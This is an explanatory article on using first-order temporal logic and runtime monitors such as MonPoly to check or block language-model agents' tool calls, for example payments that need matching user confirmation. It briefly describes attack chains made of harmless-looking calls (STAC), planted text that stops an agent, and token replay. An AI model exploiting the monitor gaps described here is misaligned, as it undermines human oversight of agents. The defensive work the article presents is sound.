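# Temporal rules that bind tool-call arguments: first-order temporal logic, trace slicing and aggregation for language-model agents

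## Tool-call traces and the limits of propositional temporal logic

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling outside functions, or tools, that do things like read an inbox, search a database or send money. Temporal rules limit what the agent may do next according to what has already happened. Many of the rules that matter in practice also concern data. For example, an agent that settles invoices should pay a supplier only after the user has confirmed that supplier and that amount. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks the events of a running system against formal rules, had formalisms for such rules well before anyone built these agents. Its oldest specification languages, the propositional temporal logics, describe the order of events but not the data in them.

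### Events and traces

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's main loop. A control program gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model outputs either its next tool call or a decision that the task is complete. A tool call has a name and arguments. In pay(ACME, 120), the name is pay and the arguments are a recipient and an amount. The tool then runs and returns a result, such as a transaction number. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each call as a record of its name, arguments, result and position in the run.

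An event is one recorded step of this kind, with a timestamp if the log has one. A trace is the finite, ordered sequence of events so far. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, and excludes the model's internal reasoning. A user's confirmation can therefore also be an event. When the user presses a button to confirm, the software around the agent logs the recipient and amount shown on the screen.

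Take an agent that pays invoices and has produced this trace:

1. confirm(ACME, 120)
2. confirm(Bolt, 80)
3. pay(ACME, 80)
4. pay(ACME, 120)
5. pay(ACME, 120)

The user confirmed 120 for ACME and 80 for Bolt. Event 3 pays ACME 80, which the user confirmed only for Bolt. Event 4 makes the confirmed payment to ACME. Event 5 repeats that payment, and whether this is a fault depends on whether a confirmation covers one payment or any number.

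### Order without data

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to the study of programs in 1977, builds its formulas from propositions, statements that are true or false at each position of a trace. In the trace above the proposition *confirm* is true at positions 1 and 2, and *pay* is true at positions 3, 4 and 5. The arguments have disappeared. Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then", and with operators of time. On finite traces, the ones that matter most here are these:

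- *once A* is true at a position if A is true there or at some earlier position. "Once confirm" is true at all five positions.
- *A since B* is true at a position if B was true there or earlier and A has been true at every position after that. "(Not pay) since confirm" is true at positions 1 and 2 and false from position 3 on.
- *always A* is true of a trace if A is true at every position. "Always (if pay, then once confirm)" means that a confirmation came before each payment.

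There is also *previous A*, true at a position if A was true one step earlier. With it, "since" has a recursive form, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, use to build their monitoring algorithm:

$$A \text{ since } B \;=\; B \;\text{ or }\; \big(A \text{ and previous}(A \text{ since } B)\big)$$

"Once B" is the special case in which A is "true". The equation reduces a statement about the whole past to one about the current event and a single stored bit.

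A monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and reports any breach of a rule. For "once confirm" it keeps one bit, initially false, and sets it to true at the first confirmation. For "(not pay) since confirm" it keeps another bit, which a confirmation sets to true, a payment sets to false, and any other event leaves unchanged. A longer formula needs more bits, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the trace. In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) call this property trace-length independence and note that every LTL formula has a monitor with it.

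The monitor can check a finished log, or it can intercept each call before the tool runs. In Elkoussy and Perez's version of the second arrangement, the monitor appends the proposed call to the trace, checks the extended trace, and lets the tool run only if no enforceable rule is definitely broken. This check can use the proposed call's arguments and the results of earlier calls, but not the proposed call's own result, which doesn't exist yet.

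Blocking works only for rules whose breach happens at a definite moment. A bad prefix is a trace that no continuation can repair, and a safety property is a rule for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix. The payment rule is a safety property, since nothing that happens after an unconfirmed payment can put a confirmation before it. "Every refund gets a confirmation message at some point" is not a safety property, because the message might still arrive, so a monitor can't reach a final verdict until the session ends. Bauer and colleagues point out that monitors that evaluate such a formula on the trace so far behave awkwardly, reporting a failure and then switching to success when the awaited event arrives.

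A formula that consists of "always" in front of past operators describes a safety property. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) recall in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* that, conversely, every safety property of propositional LTL can be written in that form. So a rule author who wants to block calls loses no expressive power by writing only about the past. Safety properties don't cover inaction, however. Tiffany and colleagues give the case of an attacker who uses planted text to persuade the agent to stop working, so that the agent makes no forbidden call for a rule to block.

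### The payment that slips through

In the running trace, the rule "a confirmation came before each payment" holds at event 3, because the proposition *pay* is true there and "once confirm" has been true since event 1. The rule also holds at events 4 and 5, so the monitor passes the whole trace, including the payment of 80 to ACME that no one agreed to.

Tightening the rule makes the results worse. A rule that each confirmation should cover only one payment can be written as "always (if pay, then previous ((not pay) since confirm))". Event 3 immediately follows a confirmation, so the payment passes. Events 4 and 5 each immediately follow a payment, so the monitor reports a breach at both. Applying the same single-use rule to each pair of recipient and amount would reject event 3, because nobody confirmed ACME with 80. It would accept event 4 and reject event 5 as a repeat. The propositional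 rule therefore accepts the payment to the wrong party, rejects the correct payment, and is right only about the duplicate.

The same loss of information occurs when researchers reduce real logs to types of action. Kekatos and colleagues replayed STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which each chain is built from calls that look harmless one at a time. Chain 395 has four calls: search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. For their most general rules the researchers kept only the class of each action and the number of the chain, which left two events, an approval in chain 395 followed by a destructive action in chain 395. The rule "no destructive action without an earlier approval" stayed silent, correctly on the information it had. It would have stayed just as silent if the approval had been for one record and the deletion had hit another. (The researchers restore the arguments for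 their more specific rules.)

Propositional logic is still enough for agent rules that concern only the order of events. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) combines LTL with hooks in the agent's software to check execution traces. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns the messages of a conversation into propositions and checks past-time rules over them.

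A proposition can test data in the current event. *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) gives the example of a proposition that is true when the current event is a number equal to 3 or greater than 10. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) have a rule that a refund must come after an approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund after an approval, the test "amount at most 42" is false and the monitor blocks the call. This works because 42 is a constant written into the rule. If the limit is instead the amount the user approved earlier, a fixed test of the current event cannot check the refund against it.

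### Listing the values in advance

There is an obvious repair when the possible values are known. Suppose the only recipients are ACME and Bolt and the only amounts are 80 and 120. Then introduce a separate proposition for each combination, such as *pay-ACME-80* and *confirm-ACME-80*, and write the rule four times:

- always (if pay-ACME-80, then once confirm-ACME-80)
- always (if pay-ACME-120, then once confirm-ACME-120)
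- always (if pay-Bolt-80, then once confirm-Bolt-80)
- always (if pay-Bolt-120, then once confirm-Bolt-120)

Event 3 now violates the copy of the rule for ACME and 80. Replacing a general rule with one copy for each combination of values is called grounding. With $n$ recipients and $m$ amounts, grounding requires $n \times m$ copies.

The rule has to check the recipient and amount together because the user confirmed them as a pair. Checking them separately would take fewer copies, with $n$ rules of the form "this recipient appeared in a confirmation" and $m$ of the form "this amount appeared in a confirmation". But event 3 would pass all of these rules, because ACME appeared in event 1 and 80 appeared in event 2.

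The product grows quickly. Fifty suppliers and every amount from 0.01 to 1,000.00 make $50 \times 100{,}000$, or five million, copies. At one bit each, they fit in well under a megabyte, but the list must be complete before the run starts, and for agents it often cannot be. Tiffany and colleagues use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent learns the right recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history during the task.

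A finished trace contains finitely many values, so a checker can take the list of values from the log. To evaluate a rule with "for every", Elkoussy and Perez's program extracts such a list, substitutes each value into the rule, and checks the resulting copies one by one. Nested quantifiers multiply the copies. In a related construction by Bauer and colleagues, the grounded formula can grow exponentially with the number of quantifiers. A monitor that runs alongside the agent can repeat the extraction after each event, but the set of copies then changes as the trace grows, so the monitor no longer checks a single LTL formula fixed in advance.

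### Why no fixed set of propositions is enough

A cleverer choice of propositions would not avoid the list. An LTL formula over finitely many propositions translates into a finite automaton, which is a monitor with a fixed number of states. It therefore suffices to show that no finite-state monitor can check the pair rule when the number of possible pairs is unlimited. This holds even if the monitor can inspect every argument of the current event, as long as its memory between events is finite.

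Suppose a monitor with $s$ states checks the rule correctly, and the user confirms $s + 1$ different pairs one after another. By the pigeonhole principle, the monitor is in the same state after confirmation $i$ as after confirmation $j$, for some $i < j$. Now suppose the agent pays the $j$-th pair. If the payment comes right after confirmation $j$, it follows the rule. If it comes right after confirmation $i$, the user has not confirmed that pair and the payment breaks the rule. The monitor is in the same state and reads the same event in both cases, so it returns the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

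With three states, for instance, four confirmations are enough to force a repeated state. Suppose the confirmations are (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80), (Crane, 45) and (Dunn, 300), and the state after the fourth is the same as after the second. Then pay(Dunn, 300) gets the same verdict whether or not the user has confirmed Dunn.

A slightly stronger version of this argument shows how much memory the rule needs. If $N$ pairs are possible, any subset of them may have been confirmed. The monitor must be in a different state for each subset, because any two subsets differ in at least one pair, and a payment of that pair must be allowed in one case and rejected in the other. There are $2^N$ subsets, so the monitor needs at least $2^N$ states, or $N$ bits. The grounded rule meets this bound because it uses one bit per pair.

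Any real field has a finite number of possible values, so in principle we could write one copy of the propositional rule for each value. In practice nobody can, because a recipient name of twenty letters alone has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possibilities.

The need for growing memory is well known in runtime verification. Havelund and colleagues give the example of a monitor that checks that a program closes only files it opened earlier, which has to store the names of the opened files. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) gives a simpler example, the rule that a value may never occur twice. No monitor can check this rule in bounded space, even if every event arrives and the events are in order. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* (2018) states more generally that propositional monitoring needs a fixed amount of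 memory, while monitoring with data can involve a number of values that grows with the trace.

Not every rule about data makes the monitor's memory grow, though. Bauer and colleagues consider the rule that a phone app may send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts. The monitor looks up each number as the message goes out and can then discard it. Memory has to grow when a rule compares the values of one event with those of arbitrarily many earlier ones, as the payment rule does.

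### Two ways out

One remedy is first-order temporal logic, which has variables for the argument values and quantifiers over them. The payment rule becomes a single formula: for every recipient $r$ and amount $a$, always (if pay($r$, $a$), then once confirm($r$, $a$)). The confirmation must have the same recipient and amount as the payment, which is why event 3 breaks the rule and event 4 does not. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time windows.

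The alternative keeps the logic propositional and handles the values in ordinary code. A program beside the monitor maintains a table of confirmed pairs. For each payment, it looks up the pair and sets a proposition in the formula, *pair-confirmed*, to true or false. The rule is then "always (if pay, then pair-confirmed)", and at event 3 the proposition is false. ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, follows this general pattern, storing values and counters outside the automaton.

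The pigeonhole argument applies to both the quantified formula and the version with outside code, so both need storage for confirmed pairs that can grow. They differ in where the rule's meaning is written. If a confirmation should expire after one payment, the change is visible in the quantified formula, where "once" becomes "since". In the version with outside code, a programmer changes the table so that a payment deletes its entry, and the formula does not change.

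## First-order temporal logic: binding an argument once and using it later

First-order temporal logic can state the payment rule because a variable bound to a value from a payment keeps that value when the formula refers to earlier events. The metric version, MFOTL, can also limit how far back or ahead to look.

The monitoring method grew out of database research. In 1995 Jan Chomicki published a way to check temporal constraints on a database while its contents change. In 2008 David Basin, Felix Klaedtke, Samuel Müller and Birgit Pfitzmann extended it to formulas that freely nest past operators and time-limited future ones. Basin, Klaedtke, Müller and Eugen Zălinescu published a longer journal version in 2015. This work produced the monitoring tool MonPoly, which Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded agent attacks.

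### Formulas, traces and valuations

A rule author first fixes a vocabulary. It has constants, such as ACME and 120, and predicates with a set number of arguments, such as pay and confirm with two each. Formulas then come in three kinds, where each $t$ is a variable or a constant and $I$ is an interval of time:

- $p(t_1, \dots, t_n)$, $t = t'$ and $t < t'$
- not $A$, $A$ and $B$, for some $x$, $A$
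- previous$_I$ $A$, next$_I$ $A$, $A$ since$_I$ $B$, $A$ until$_I$ $B$

Everything else is an abbreviation. "For every $x$, $A$" means that no $x$ makes $A$ false, and "once$_I$ $A$" is short for "true since$_I$ $A$". An operator without an interval has no time limit.

Each position $i$ of a trace has a timestamp $\tau_i$ and a table for each predicate. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains how a log of events fits this format. For example, the event pay(ACME, 80) puts the single row (ACME, 80) into the table for pay at that position. So confirm(ACME, 120) is true at position 1 of the running trace and false at position 2. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) contrasts this with its own logic, in which predicates describe lasting facts, such as the price of a ticket. In MFOTL, a rule has to use "once" to refer to an event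 that is over.

All positions share one fixed domain, the set of values that variables range over. The domain has to include values that haven't appeared yet. If the agent first reads a supplier's account number at event 40, that number was already in the domain at event 1.

A valuation $v$ assigns a domain value to each variable. Whether a formula is true depends on the trace, the valuation and the position. "Not", "and" and the comparisons work as usual, and these are the past clauses and the quantifier, with positions counted from 1:

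- $p(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ is true at $i$ under $v$ if the row $(v(t_1), \dots, v(t_n))$ is in the table for $p$ at $i$.
- "For some $x$, $A$" is true at $i$ under $v$ if the domain has a value $d$ such that $A$ is true at $i$ once $x$ has the value $d$ and all other variables keep theirs.
- "Previous$_I$ $A$" is true at $i$ under $v$ if $i > 1$, $\tau_i - \tau_{i-1}$ lies in $I$, and $A$ is true at $i - 1$ under $v$.
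- "$A$ since$_I$ $B$" is true at $i$ under $v$ if there is a position $j \le i$ such that $\tau_i - \tau_j$ lies in $I$, $B$ is true at $j$ under $v$, and $A$ is true under $v$ at every $k$ with $j < k \le i$.

*Theory MFOTL*, a version of these definitions for the proof assistant Isabelle, has the same clauses. Only the quantifier changes the valuation $v$. The temporal operators change the position but not $v$, which is why an argument bound at one event is available at another.

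### The payment rule

In this notation the payment rule is

$$\text{always, for every } x, y:\; \text{pay}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{once confirm}(x,y)$$

Event 3 of the running trace is pay(ACME, 80). The quantifier ranges over infinitely many pairs, but pay($x$, $y$) is false for every pair except (ACME, 80), so the implication is trivially true for all the others. For (ACME, 80), the rule requires confirm(ACME, 80) at position 3 or earlier. The only confirmations up to that point are (ACME, 120) at position 1 and (Bolt, 80) at position 2, so event 3 breaks the rule. Event 4 is pay(ACME, 120), which satisfies the rule because the same pair was confirmed at position 1.

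MonPoly takes the negation of the rule as its input, without the outer "always" and "for every":

`pay(x,y) AND NOT ONCE confirm(x,y)`

Its output at each position is the list of valuations that make this formula true. At event 3 that is (ACME, 80), so the operator sees which payment caused the breach. (Not every formula has a finite list of answers. Safe-range formulas, which have one, belong to the discussion of finite tables.)

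Here, "for every $x$, $y$" can go before or after "always" without changing the meaning, because the domain is the same at every position. If the domain could grow during the run, quantifiers at the front might miss a recipient that appeared later.

### Where the quantifiers go

Other changes of position do matter. Consider the rule that the user must have confirmed the recipient with some amount, and the amount for someone:

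$$\text{pay}(x,y) \rightarrow (\text{once, for some } z,\ \text{confirm}(x,z)) \text{ and } (\text{once, for some } w,\ \text{confirm}(w,y))$$

Like the separate grounded rules for recipients and amounts, this lets event 3 through, because each "once" is free to pick its own event.

The same thing can happen without extra variables if the log splits a confirmation into two facts, such as to(ACME) and sum(120). Then "once to($x$) and once sum($y$)" again accepts the recipient from one confirmation and the amount from another. The rule's author has to write "once (to($x$) and sum($y$))", which requires both facts at a single position.

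This in turn depends on how the software writes the log. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) require each tool call to produce one position, however many facts it makes true. They warn that a monitor fed the facts one at a time would place them at successive positions and stretch every time window, without any error message. For the split confirmation, the error would at least be obvious, because to(ACME) and sum(120) would never be true at the same position and the monitor would block every payment.

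Separate operators are right when the rule is about separate events. In the same study, an agent that plans medical evacuation flights may launch mission $m$ only if clearance for $m$ and launch authority for $m$ both arrived within a set time. These are two decisions by two parties, so each gets its own "once". The shared $m$ ensures that both concern the same flight.

"For some" can also end up too far out. Basin and colleagues use the policy that a manager must approve every published report within six days. The formula for a breach is

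`publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)`

The policy needs `EXISTS m`. Without it, `m` would be a free variable, which is read as if the rule began with "for every `m`". The policy would then require an approval from every value in the domain, and no report could comply. MonPoly rejects this version because a single unapproved report would produce infinitely many pairs of report and manager as answers.

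The report policy depends on later events, so the monitor has to wait up to six days for a verdict and cannot use the policy to block a call. Rules for blocking should depend only on the current call and earlier events. In propositional logic, this restriction doesn't reduce the range of safety properties that can be expressed. But Basin and colleagues point out that some first-order safety properties have no equivalent of the form "always $A$", where $A$ contains only past and time-limited future operators. In 2008 they also didn't know whether past operators alone could express as much as past and time-limited future operators together.

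### Confirmations that work once

Under the rule so far, event 5 passes as well, because the confirmation at position 1 is still in the past and always will be. To make a confirmation good for one payment, we require that no such payment has happened since:

$$\text{pay}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{previous}\big((\text{not pay}(x,y)) \text{ since confirm}(x,y)\big)$$

The "previous" is necessary because, by definition, the left side of "since" has to be true at the current position too, and "not pay($x$, $y$)" is false at a payment. Without "previous", the rule would reject every payment that isn't at the same position as its own confirmation.

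We can follow the formula through the trace by listing the open pairs after each event. A pair ($x$, $y$) is open if it makes "(not pay($x$, $y$)) since confirm($x$, $y$)" true at that point.

| Event | Verdict | Open pairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. confirm(ACME, 120) | | (ACME, 120) |
| 2. confirm(Bolt, 80) | | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) |
| 3. pay(ACME, 80) | breach | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) |
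| 4. pay(ACME, 120) | allowed | (Bolt, 80) |
| 5. pay(ACME, 120) | breach | (Bolt, 80) |

Event 3 doesn't use up ACME's confirmation, because the amount is different. This is where the propositional version of the rule went wrong.

Whoever writes the rule must also decide what counts as a payment. If pay records the attempt, a transfer that the bank rejects still uses up the confirmation. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with optional approval of exact calls, also counts attempts. A reviewer approves one specific call, such as sending a given text to a given address, and trusted software issues a permit for it. The call goes through only if an unused permit matches its operation and all its arguments, and the permit is used up even if the tool then fails. To allow retries, the rule could instead refer to an event that the software logs after a successful transfer, but then two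 calls sent in quick succession could both pass before the first result comes back.

Suppose the user owes ACME for two invoices of 120 each, and the trace is confirm(ACME, 120), confirm(ACME, 120), pay(ACME, 120), pay(ACME, 120). After the two confirmations, only one pair is still open. The first payment closes it, and the monitor blocks the second payment even though the user wanted it.

Rewriting the formula can't solve this. If the user had one invoice and pressed the button twice by accident, the trace would be exactly the same, and blocking the second payment would be right. So the log needs more information. Let the software give each confirmation a number and have each payment cite it:

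1. confirm(7, ACME, 120)
2. confirm(8, ACME, 120)
3. pay(7, ACME, 120)
4. pay(8, ACME, 120)

The rule gets a third variable:

$$\text{pay}(c,x,y) \rightarrow \text{previous}\big((\text{not pay}(c,x,y)) \text{ since confirm}(c,x,y)\big)$$

Both payments pass, and a second pay(7, ACME, 120) would not. An accidental double press no longer matters if the software gives both presses the same number. All this relies on the numbers being unique to each intended payment, so the trusted software should create them and not the model. If every press is supposed to get a fresh number, a further formula can check for reuse:

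$$\text{confirm}(c,x,y) \rightarrow \text{not previous once, for some } u, w,\ \text{confirm}(c,u,w)$$

*Agenra* does not need a number in the call. Every approval adds a new permit, and a call can use any unused permit that matches it, so two identical approvals allow two identical calls. To state that in logic, we would have to compare the number of payments of a pair with the number of its confirmations, using aggregation operators.

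### Confirmations that expire

Suppose a confirmation should lapse after 300 seconds. The obvious change is to put the window on "since":

$$\text{pay}(c,x,y) \rightarrow \text{previous}\big((\text{not pay}(c,x,y)) \text{ since}_{[0,300)}\ \text{confirm}(c,x,y)\big)$$

This is wrong because "since" measures time from the position where we evaluate it, and "previous" has moved that position back by one event. Suppose the user confirms at second 0 and the agent pays at second 4,000, with no event in between. The previous event is the confirmation, whose age at that position is zero, so the rule allows the payment even though it comes more than an hour after the confirmation. In a busy log, the error would be a second or two and might never show up in tests.

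The window has to go on an operator that we evaluate at the payment:

$$\text{pay}(c,x,y) \rightarrow \text{once}_{[0,300)}\ \text{confirm}(c,x,y) \text{ and previous}\big((\text{not pay}(c,x,y)) \text{ since confirm}(c,x,y)\big)$$

This rule has two "once"-like operators side by side, which caused the earlier problem with recipients and amounts. They cause no problem here because only one confirmation has the number $c$, so both operators must match the same event.

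Existing payment software has the same combination. *APEX* (2026), a system for payments by agents, accepts a token only if its signature is valid, it hasn't expired and nobody has used it before. Tokens last 300 seconds. In tests, it blocked all 20 attempts to replay a used token. The ten expiry trials all used tokens within their 300 seconds and all succeeded, so they didn't test whether the system rejects late tokens. Kekatos and colleagues did test a time limit from both sides, using MonPoly on logs they wrote themselves. With a 24-hour limit on consent, an export made 12 hours after consent passed the check and one made 48 hours after failed it.

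### Storing a value instead of quantifying over it

In the payment rule, $x$ and $y$ get their values from the payment itself, so we only need to copy the current arguments and compare them with other events, rather than quantify over a whole domain. Two older ideas work this way.

The freeze quantifier adds such copying to LTL. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, study it on data words. A data word is a sequence in which every position has a letter from a finite alphabet and one value from an infinite set, and the only test on values is whether two are equal. The trace "confirm 7, confirm 8, pay 7, pay 8" is a data word. The operator $\downarrow_r$ stores the current value in register $r$, and $\uparrow_r$ is true at a position whose value equals the stored one. The rule that each payment cites a confirmed number becomes

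$$\text{always}\big(\text{pay} \rightarrow\ \downarrow_1 \text{once}(\text{confirm and} \uparrow_1)\big)$$

Their main interest is in which versions of the logic have a decidable satisfiability problem, which matters for finding conflicts between rules. For monitoring, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* allows several registers per event. Its example is a bank policy that a customer who moves $2,000 or more may make no other transaction for three days. The formula freezes the customer, the transaction number and the sum. Because a register holds exactly one value at a time, "for some value in the register" and "for every value in the register" mean the same thing, so the person writing the formula can't choose the wrong quantifier.

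Full quantification is useful in two situations. One is a position with many rows. When a search returns thirty records and the agent proposes to delete them all, "the user approved every record" and "the user approved some record" are very different rules, and a single register can't hold thirty values. The other is a rule about values that don't occur in the current event. Take the requirement that every manager now in office has approved the payment:

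$$\text{pay}(x,y) \rightarrow \text{for every } m:\ \big((\text{not dismiss}(m)) \text{ since appoint}(m)\big) \rightarrow \text{once approve}(m,x,y)$$

A freeze quantifier at the payment could store the recipient and the amount, but no manager's name is there to store.

A register automaton is a state machine with finitely many states and a fixed number of registers that store values. *Runtime Verification Based on Register Automata* (Grigore, Distefano and colleagues, 2012) uses register automata to monitor Java programs. Each transition can test whether a register equals or differs from an argument of the current event, and can then overwrite registers with that event's arguments. The automaton is nondeterministic, so the monitor may follow many runs at once, and it reports an error if any run reaches a final state.

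One register is enough to catch a number that the agent pays twice. A run stores the number at the first payment and accepts if it comes up again. But no fixed number of registers is enough to catch every payment without a confirmation and avoid false alarms. Suppose an automaton with $m$ registers accepts every trace that contains such a payment, and it reads $m + 1$ confirmations with different numbers, followed by a payment that cites a number found nowhere else. Some run accepts this trace. Just before the payment, that run has at most $m$ values in its registers, so at least one confirmed number is missing from them. If the payment cites the missing number instead, all comparisons have the same results and the same run accepts, although the user did confirm this payment. Following more runs in parallel doesn't help, since one accepting run is enough for a false alarm.

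Demri and Lazić give the related example that no one-way nondeterministic register automaton accepts exactly the traces in which all values differ. Their own automata are stronger because they can split into branches that must all succeed and can also move backward. At a payment, such an automaton could store the number and move back through the trace to look for its confirmation. A monitor that worked this way would have to keep the log.

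Unlike MFOTL variables, though, registers can change value during a run. Grigore and colleagues want to check that user input never reaches a sensitive operation without passing through a sanitizer, however many times the program combines it with other strings in between. Similarly, an agent might copy a confidential file to a second name, then to a third, and finally email it. A register holds the file's current name, and a run can replace it at every copy. An MFOTL variable keeps its value, so each new name needs its own variable, and no single formula covers every possible number of copies.

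Agents do produce such chains. In the evacuation study, a patient's record can travel along any sequence of open channels between computers, and the agent can open new ones. Kekatos and colleagues argue that first-order temporal rules can't in general express this kind of reachability. They compute it in a separate monitor and use the temporal rule to check whether someone authorized the release in time.

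## Evaluating rules with finite tables, including rules about values never seen

To find the valuations that break a rule, MonPoly uses the operations with which a relational database answers queries. Its input is the negated rule, or violation form, which for the payment rule was

`pay(x,y) AND NOT ONCE confirm(x,y)`

### Computing the tables

For each part of the formula, MonPoly computes a table with one column per free variable. The rows are the values that make that part true at the current event. The tables for predicates come straight from the log, and from there MonPoly works outward:

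- For "A and B" it joins the two tables, combining each row of A with each row of B that has the same values in the shared columns.
- For "A or B" it takes the union of the rows.
- For "for some $x$, A" it deletes the column $x$, which database theory calls a projection.
- For "A and not B" it takes the difference, keeping the rows of A that match no row of B.

None of these operations uses earlier events. To handle the past, MonPoly stores a table for each temporal operator and carries it from one event to the next. The update is simplest for "once confirm($x$, $y$)", where MonPoly adds the current rows of confirm to the stored ones. Basin and colleagues treat the stored table as one more predicate in the log, so the rest of the formula becomes an ordinary database query.

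On the running trace, the tables look like this:

| Event | pay($x$, $y$) | confirm($x$, $y$) | once confirm($x$, $y$), stored | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | (ACME, 120) | (ACME, 120) | empty |
| 2 | empty | (Bolt, 80) | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) | empty |
| 3 | (ACME, 80) | empty | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) | (ACME, 80) |
| 4 | (ACME, 120) | empty | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) | empty |
| 5 | (ACME, 120) | empty | (ACME, 120), (Bolt, 80) | empty |

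At event 3, the pay table's only row is not in the stored table, so subtracting the stored table leaves that row, which is the unconfirmed payment. Event 5 passes because this version of the rule lets one confirmation cover any number of payments.

For "A since B", the new stored table has the current rows of B and those old rows for which A is still true. The single-use rule has "(not pay) since confirm". Here the monitor deletes the rows that appear in pay, so if $T_i$ is the stored table after event $i$,

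$$T_i = \text{confirm}_i \cup (T_{i-1} \setminus \text{pay}_i)$$

This is the list of open pairs from the previous section. If the operator has a time window, each row also has an age, which starts at 0. At every event, the monitor adds the time elapsed since the previous event, and it drops a row once the row's age is outside the window. Suppose the window is 300 seconds, and the user confirms (ACME, 120) at second 0 and (Bolt, 80) at second 200. When an event arrives at second 310, the ages are 310 and 110, so the monitor drops ACME's row and keeps Bolt's.

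A monitor can also compute a stored table from its previous version, which helps with the chain of copied files that no single MFOTL formula could follow. *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, by Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, extends MFOTL with definitions that may refer to themselves. We could define a file $f$ as tainted if someone marks it confidential now, if it was tainted at the previous event, or if the agent now copies it from a file that was tainted at the previous event. Each copy of a tainted file adds a row to the table, however long the chain gets, and emailing any file in the table breaks the rule.

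### Values that no event has mentioned

Negation is difficult to evaluate with finite tables. After event 2, the formula "not once confirm($x$, $y$)" is true of (Crane, 45), (ACME, 121), and every other pair except two, so no finite table can list all the pairs that satisfy it. MonPoly doesn't need that list for the payment rule, because pay($x$, $y$) supplies a single pair and computing the difference only requires looking that pair up among the confirmed ones. Similarly, "recipients the user has never confirmed" is an infinite set, but "the recipient of this payment, if the user has never confirmed it" has at most one member.

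The property behind this distinction is domain independence. As Raszyk, Basin and colleagues (2023) define it in *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries*, a query is domain-independent if it gives the same answer on any two databases that agree on all tables and constants, even if their domains differ. "Not once confirm($x$, $y$)" fails, since every value we add to the domain adds rows to the answer. A formula with a plain yes-or-no answer can fail too:

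$$\text{for every } r:\ \text{once, for some } a,\ \text{confirm}(r,a)$$

After event 2, this is true if ACME and Bolt are the only values in the domain and false if the domain also contains Crane. The trace is the same in both cases, so the trace alone is not enough to tell whether this is true.

Ideally a tool would accept exactly the domain-independent formulas, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary formula is domain-independent. Suppose one could. Take any formula $A$ that has no free variables and whose quantifiers range only over values in the tables, and run the program on "$A$ and not $q(x)$", where $q$ is a predicate that $A$ doesn't use. If no finite tables make $A$ true, the new formula's answer is always empty, so it is domain-independent. If some finite tables make $A$ true, then with those tables and an empty $q$ the new formula's answer is the whole domain, so it is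 not domain-independent. The program would therefore decide whether any finite tables make $A$ true, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved undecidable in 1950.

### The safe-range test

Tools instead check the formula's syntax. A variable is range-restricted if the syntax guarantees that its values come only from the tables or from constants in the formula. In the 2008 version by Basin and colleagues, a predicate restricts all its variables, and "$x$ = ACME" restricts $x$. "A and B" restricts every variable that A or B restricts, while "A or B" restricts only the variables that both restrict. "A since B" restricts the variables that B restricts, and "not A" restricts none. A formula is safe-range if all its free variables are range-restricted and every "for some $x$" in it applies to a subformula that restricts $x$.

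This test rejects some harmless formulas. For example, "$B$ and not $B$ and not $q(x)$" is domain-independent because it is never true, but the test rejects it because nothing in it restricts $x$.

Even a safe-range formula can be unsuitable for tables, because every stored table has to be finite, not only the final answer. Suppose the log repeats the current supplier list at each event, and a rule forbids paying anyone who was off the list at some moment in the last 300 seconds:

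$$\text{pay}(x,y) \text{ and once}_{[0,300)}\ \text{not listed}(x)$$

The answer is finite, but the table for "once" would have to hold everyone who was ever off the list. Basin and colleagues have a rewriting step for this case, which moves the payment inside:

$$\text{pay}(x,y) \text{ and once}_{[0,300)}\big(\text{not listed}(x) \text{ and eventually}_{[0,300)}\ \text{for some } z,\ \text{pay}(x,z)\big)$$

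The two formulas are equivalent, and the stored table now contains only recipients that the agent pays. But "eventually" makes the monitor wait up to 300 seconds for its verdict, so the rewritten rule can't block the payment.

VeriMon has a short, exact version of the test. It is a monitor for MFOTL that Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. Its conditions in *Theory MFOTL* include these:

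- "A and not B" passes if A and B both pass and every free variable of B also occurs in A.
- "(Not A) since B" passes if A and B both pass and every free variable of A also occurs in B.
- "A or B" passes if both parts pass and have the same free variables.

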